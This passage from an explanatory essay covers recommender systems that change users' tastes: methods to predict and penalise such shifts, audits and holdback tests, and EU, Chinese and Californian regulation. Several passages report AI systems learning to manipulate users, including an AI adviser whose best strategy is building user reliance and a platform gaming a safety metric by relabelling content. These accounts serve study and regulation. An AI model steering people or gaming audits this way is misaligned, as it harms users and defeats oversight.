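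Carroll and colleagues propose a way to avoid choosing one baseline. They call a system "unambiguously desirable" if it is at least as good as having no system, judged by any taste the person could end up with. Better pop recommendations might pass this test, since even an opera lover would rather hear good pop than bad pop. A year of opera would fail because the pop lover would rate it too low. But when the possible tastes differ strongly, the only system that passes may be one that does nothing. The researchers compared eight objectives, and each either rewarded undesirable influence in some cases or was too cautious to be practical.

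### Predicting a shift and penalising it

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) offers a method that a company could use before it releases a new recommender. The first step is to train a model of how users' tastes change, using the lists each user saw and the items she picked. Since nobody can observe her taste directly, the model estimates a taste that would make her recorded choices likely, given an assumed rule for how people choose. Under this rule, if a list contains one copy of each item, the chance of picking an item is proportional to e^(βm), where m is how well it matches her taste and β is how consistently she follows her taste. If she chooses between two songs and one matches her taste better by one point, she picks it 73% of the time when β is 1 and 98% of the time when β is 4.

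The company then simulates the new recommender. The model predicts a user's taste, the new recommender produces a list for her, and the model simulates her choice. The program adds this choice to her history and repeats the process. The company runs this simulation many times to estimate how her taste is likely to change.

Next, the company compares the predicted tastes with ones it considers safe. Carroll and colleagues use two baselines, the user's taste at the start and the taste she would develop from random recommendations. For each baseline, they measure how much more she values her choices than she would have with that taste. If random recommendations would leave the pop fan with the tastes in the third row of the table, a month of opera is 9 − 2 = 7 points from the first baseline and 9 − 4 = 5 from the second.

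Finally, the company trains the recommender to avoid these gaps. In the experiments, the penalised system earned credit for an item's value to the user, weighting equally her current taste, her starting taste and her taste under random recommendations. Once the listener has changed, opera earns 9 + 2 + 4 = 15 a month. Pop would have earned 7 + 7 + 6 = 20 if the service had left her alone, so converting her reduces the penalised system's credit.

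Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users, whose true tastes they could look up. They programmed the users to choose more consistently when they had certain tastes, which made them more rewarding to serve, and to drift towards tastes that promised more enjoyment. These are the results for recommenders that planned ahead and trained on the learned user model:

| Value of the items users chose, judged by | Ordinary recommender | Penalised recommender |
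|---|---|---|
| Their current taste | 6.40 | 5.48 |
| Their starting taste | −1.24 | 5.61 |
| Their taste under random recommendations | −1.83 | 4.43 |

With the ordinary recommender, users came to choose things they would have disliked earlier. The penalty largely prevented this but reduced engagement by 14%, or by 30% when the recommenders trained on the true simulated users instead of the learned model. Carroll and colleagues describe the loss as slight, but few companies would consider it so.

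Worryingly, the learned model was also less accurate about the ordinary recommender, which changed people more. It estimated that recommender's total score at 7.2, when the true figure was about 3.4. Its estimate for the penalised one was 15.2, close to the true 15.5, and it still ranked the two correctly.

The method's main weakness is that a real company would have to learn the user model from people its earlier recommenders had already influenced. If the service has never shown pop fans a month of opera, its records contain little evidence of how they would react. Carroll and colleagues hope that data from many different recommenders would help. But the service's earlier recommendations would still have shaped the starting taste, so the method could protect a taste that the company itself had created.

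Ashton and Franklin also object to treating random recommendations as natural, and to penalising changes that people welcome. The simulation doesn't show how often the method is needed, because the researchers chose a setting in which changing users would benefit the recommender. In *Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another*, Dean, Dong and colleagues (2024) argue that designers should use mathematical models of this kind to monitor systems in use as well as to predict their effects.

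### Why one check is not enough

A penalty allows a service to change someone's taste if the extra engagement is large enough. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) instead proposes a cap on how far a system may move someone's preferences from a baseline, both in one step and in total. Suppose the limits are half a point a month and two points overall. A service that moved the listener towards opera by the full half point each month would have to stop after four months. Without the overall limit, it could move her score by six points in a year without breaking the monthly limit.

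Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, proved a related result about an AI adviser whose user relies on it more as they talk. Limiting the adviser's influence only at launch can't guarantee a limit on how much control the user eventually loses, because that influence changes during the conversation. A cap that holds throughout works better, as does wiping the adviser's memory often enough that it has no time to benefit from building reliance. In one example, the adviser's best strategy is to build reliance in sessions of 16 rounds but not in sessions of 15. Neither measure undoes earlier steering. Oberman's model leaves out changes in what people want, but the lesson probably carries over to taste. An auditor who tests a recommender on new accounts for a week could miss its effects on people over a year.

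### Simpler measures

Even without a model of how tastes change, companies can log what the recommender predicted, what it showed, how likely it was to show each item and what the user did. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026) proposes an audit of news recommenders that keeps separate records of what people seem to prefer, what they were shown and what they consumed. For example, suppose opera rises from 5% to 60% of a woman's listening. If the log shows that opera also rose from 5% to 80% of her recommendations, she may be listening to more of it because she was shown more, rather than because she has a new passion for it.

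Recommending some songs at random helps a music service correct its mistakes about songs and shows how people respond to unfamiliar music. But an occasional random song shows only what a listener will play at the time, so the service can't learn from it how a year of different recommendations would change her tastes.

A long holdback test, which keeps some users on an old version of the system, could come closer to measuring taste. Netflix's 60-day test measured viewing. To measure taste, a service would have to run the test for a year or more, then offer both groups the same choices on the same neutral page. If about 20% of people choose opera, reliably detecting a difference of one percentage point takes roughly 26,000 people in each group. If half leave during the test and only a fifth of the rest take part in the final choice, each group must start with about 260,000. A large service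 could run a test of this size, but the groups might stop being comparable if one version drove away more people who dislike opera than the other did.

The closest field evidence concerns politics. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Andrew Guess and colleagues (2023) gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed instead of the usual ranked one for about three months in late 2020. These users spent much less time on the platforms, but the researchers found no significant effect on how polarised their opinions were.

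Services can also ask people what they want. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) write in *Recognising the importance of preference change* that companies have widely abandoned users' ratings because past behaviour predicts future behaviour better. That is a weak reason to ignore ratings when the concern is that the system has changed people's behaviour. Each year, a service could ask a sample of listeners what they would like to hear more of over the next year, and later compare their answers with what it played them.

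User controls depend on people noticing a problem, and they don't always work. In *Does This Button Work?* (2022), the Mozilla Foundation used data from more than 20,000 YouTube users to test the site's controls. Pressing "Not interested" prevented only about 11% of unwanted recommendations, and "Don't recommend channel" about 43%. A button that resets the user's profile would be more drastic, but it can't undo changes that recommendations have already made to the user's taste.

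Another option is to reward the system only for immediate results, so that it gains nothing from changing people to get better results later. Carroll and colleagues' 2024 paper shows why this helps only partly. Such a system favours clickbait, which attracts clicks at once but erodes trust over time. A system that also counts later results may avoid clickbait, which was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring rewards for longer-term results.

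### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned certain manipulative systems since February 2025, with fines of up to €35m or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission published guidelines that month on how it interprets each element of the ban, but they don't bind the courts.

**Technique.** To be banned, a system must use subliminal techniques that people can't consciously perceive, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones. A predicted rating that a service deliberately inflated could well count as deceptive. A listener can perceive a daily recommendation of opera, and it isn't false. Despite the word "purposefully", the Commission's guidelines allow for systems that learn manipulative techniques in training, even if nobody designed them to manipulate.

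**Distortion of behaviour.** The technique must aim to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. This requirement applies the third baseline to decisions rather than tastes. After a year, the listener picks opera because she enjoys it, and she knows what she is choosing. It would be hard to identify an evening when the service impaired her judgement.

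The distortion must cause **significant harm** or be reasonably likely to. The harm can be physical, psychological or financial, and it can build up over time, so the rule can cover slow effects. In its guidelines, the Commission gives the example of a music platform that infers listeners' moods and recommends songs to match, while avoiding too many depressing ones. The Commission thinks this is unlikely to cause significant harm.

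A separate ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation, but it also requires material distortion of their behavior and significant harm. Article 5 could apply to a recommender that gradually drew a vulnerable person into ruinous gambling. It would almost certainly not apply to one that shifted someone's taste from pop to opera, even if it did so secretly and for money.

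### The Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms, regulates recommenders whether or not they manipulate anyone. Under Article 27, platforms must explain in plain language the main factors that determine their recommendations and, if they offer several options, let users switch between them easily. Article 38 requires the largest platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't rely on profiling. These platforms must also assess and reduce serious risks, including risks to users' well-being. Most of these duties don't apply to Netflix because it chooses its own catalogue instead of hosting what users upload.

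A listener who suspected that a large platform was changing her taste could switch to the version without profiling. But that version might just be a list of what is popular, and the Music Lab experiments showed that such a list can strongly affect what people choose. Most people also keep the default. And users can't tell from a statement that recommendations depend on "your viewing history" whether the system gains by changing what they like.

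Enforcement of the DSA has so far concentrated on issues other than recommender systems. The first fine, €120m against X in December 2025, concerned the platform's blue ticks, its advertising archive and researchers' access to data. However, a Dutch court ruled on the non-profiling option in October 2025, ordering Meta to stop switching Facebook and Instagram users back to a profiled feed after they had chosen one without profiling.

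TikTok's case is closer to shaping habits. *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth*, from the Brussels think tank EPC, recounts how TikTok launched a programme that paid users for screen time while it was under investigation for addictive design, then withdrew it after the Commission opened a new case. In February 2026 the Commission reached the preliminary view that TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and highly personalised recommendations broke the law. The company could then respond before any final decision. EPC argues that vulnerable users remain exposed during years of litigation over whether a harm is "significant".

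The DSA also requires the largest platforms to pay for independent audits every year. Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Checkbox*, examined the first reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. The auditors used methods from financial auditing, such as inspecting documents and interviewing managers, and differed widely in how deeply they tested the software. Platforms' own explanations can be unreliable evidence. *Beyond the Checkbox* cites earlier research on TikTok accounts that had never commented on anything. TikTok told these accounts that it showed them 34% of their videos because they had "commented on similar videos".

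Solarova and colleagues recommend testing platforms with simulated users. This would catch false explanations and could reveal what a platform shows to different kinds of people, but it can't show how recommendations change tastes, because simulated users have none. Reading the code also has limits. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) was based on only part of the platform's code and lists the dead ends that resulted. A platform can also cheat on a known test. *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm* (2026) describes how a platform could improve its safety score by relabelling content without reducing the amount of harmful material people see. Similarly, if a regulator limited how much opera the service could recommend to pop fans, the service might relabel some of it as "cinematic vocals".

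### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026 the Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act, which would replace the EU's main law on unfair commercial practices. The European Parliament and the member states' governments have not yet taken positions, and the rules would apply only 12 months after the law entered into force, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). Article 10 would ban online interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers or otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. Unlike the DSA's similar ban, it would apply to every business with an online interface, so it would cover Netflix. The Commission could fine businesses up to 6% of their worldwide turnover for infringements across the EU.

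The proposal also covers addictive design. Along with the KIDS Act, a separate recent proposal on children's safety online, it is the first EU legislative text to use that term in its operative provisions (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026, *From Buzzword to Legal Category*). The proposed consumer law would give users an off switch for addictive features (Stanciuc, 2026, *Digital Fairness Act*). Domínguez de Olazábal, who advises the campaign group European Digital Rights, objects that the proposal still leaves too much responsibility with users (2026, *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*). This is a particular problem for changes in taste, because someone who has come to love what the service shows her has no reason to look for the switch.

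The proposal's definition of a "transactional decision" could matter more than the switch. It makes clear that continuing to use a service counts as such a decision, according to *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026). A regulator could therefore look at the extra hours someone spent watching because of a manipulative design, without having to find a purchase it caused. If a service deliberately narrowed a viewer's taste to keep her subscribed, the law might apply, but the regulator would still have to show manipulation or material distortion. A gradual change in taste that she enjoyed would probably remain lawful if nobody had designed the system to manipulate her.

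### China and California

China's rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, come closest to covering slow changes in taste. Companies must let users switch off personalised recommendations and select or delete the tags that describe them. They must also review their algorithms regularly and may not design them to make users addicted or spend too much. In November 2024, regulators began a campaign in which they told platforms to stop pushing very similar content at people and to prevent "information cocoons". Officials can therefore object to a narrowing feed without first proving harm.

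But they would be judging the variety of what people see, not whether people's tastes have changed. A service could still lead the pop fan to opera through a varied mix of composers and singers. The rules also require platforms to promote "mainstream values", so they limit companies' power over taste partly by giving the state more of it. The fines are small, at 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (roughly $1,400 to $14,000).

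The United States has no general federal law on recommenders, but some states restrict them for children. A California law signed in 2024 prohibits platforms from giving minors an "addictive feed" without a parent's consent. Under the law, a feed is addictive if it uses information about the user to select what she sees, so nobody has to prove that it is actually addictive. Minors can still see posts from accounts they have chosen to follow. In September 2025, a federal appeals court left most of the law in place. From January 2027, platforms must make reasonable efforts to work out which users are minors, rather than restricting feeds only for users they know to be minors.

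The law would stop a social media platform's personalised feed from slowly changing a 15-year-old's taste, however harmless the change looked, but also from introducing her to opera that she would have been glad to discover. It would no longer apply to her once she turned 18, and because it covers only media that users create or share, it doesn't limit what a film service can recommend.
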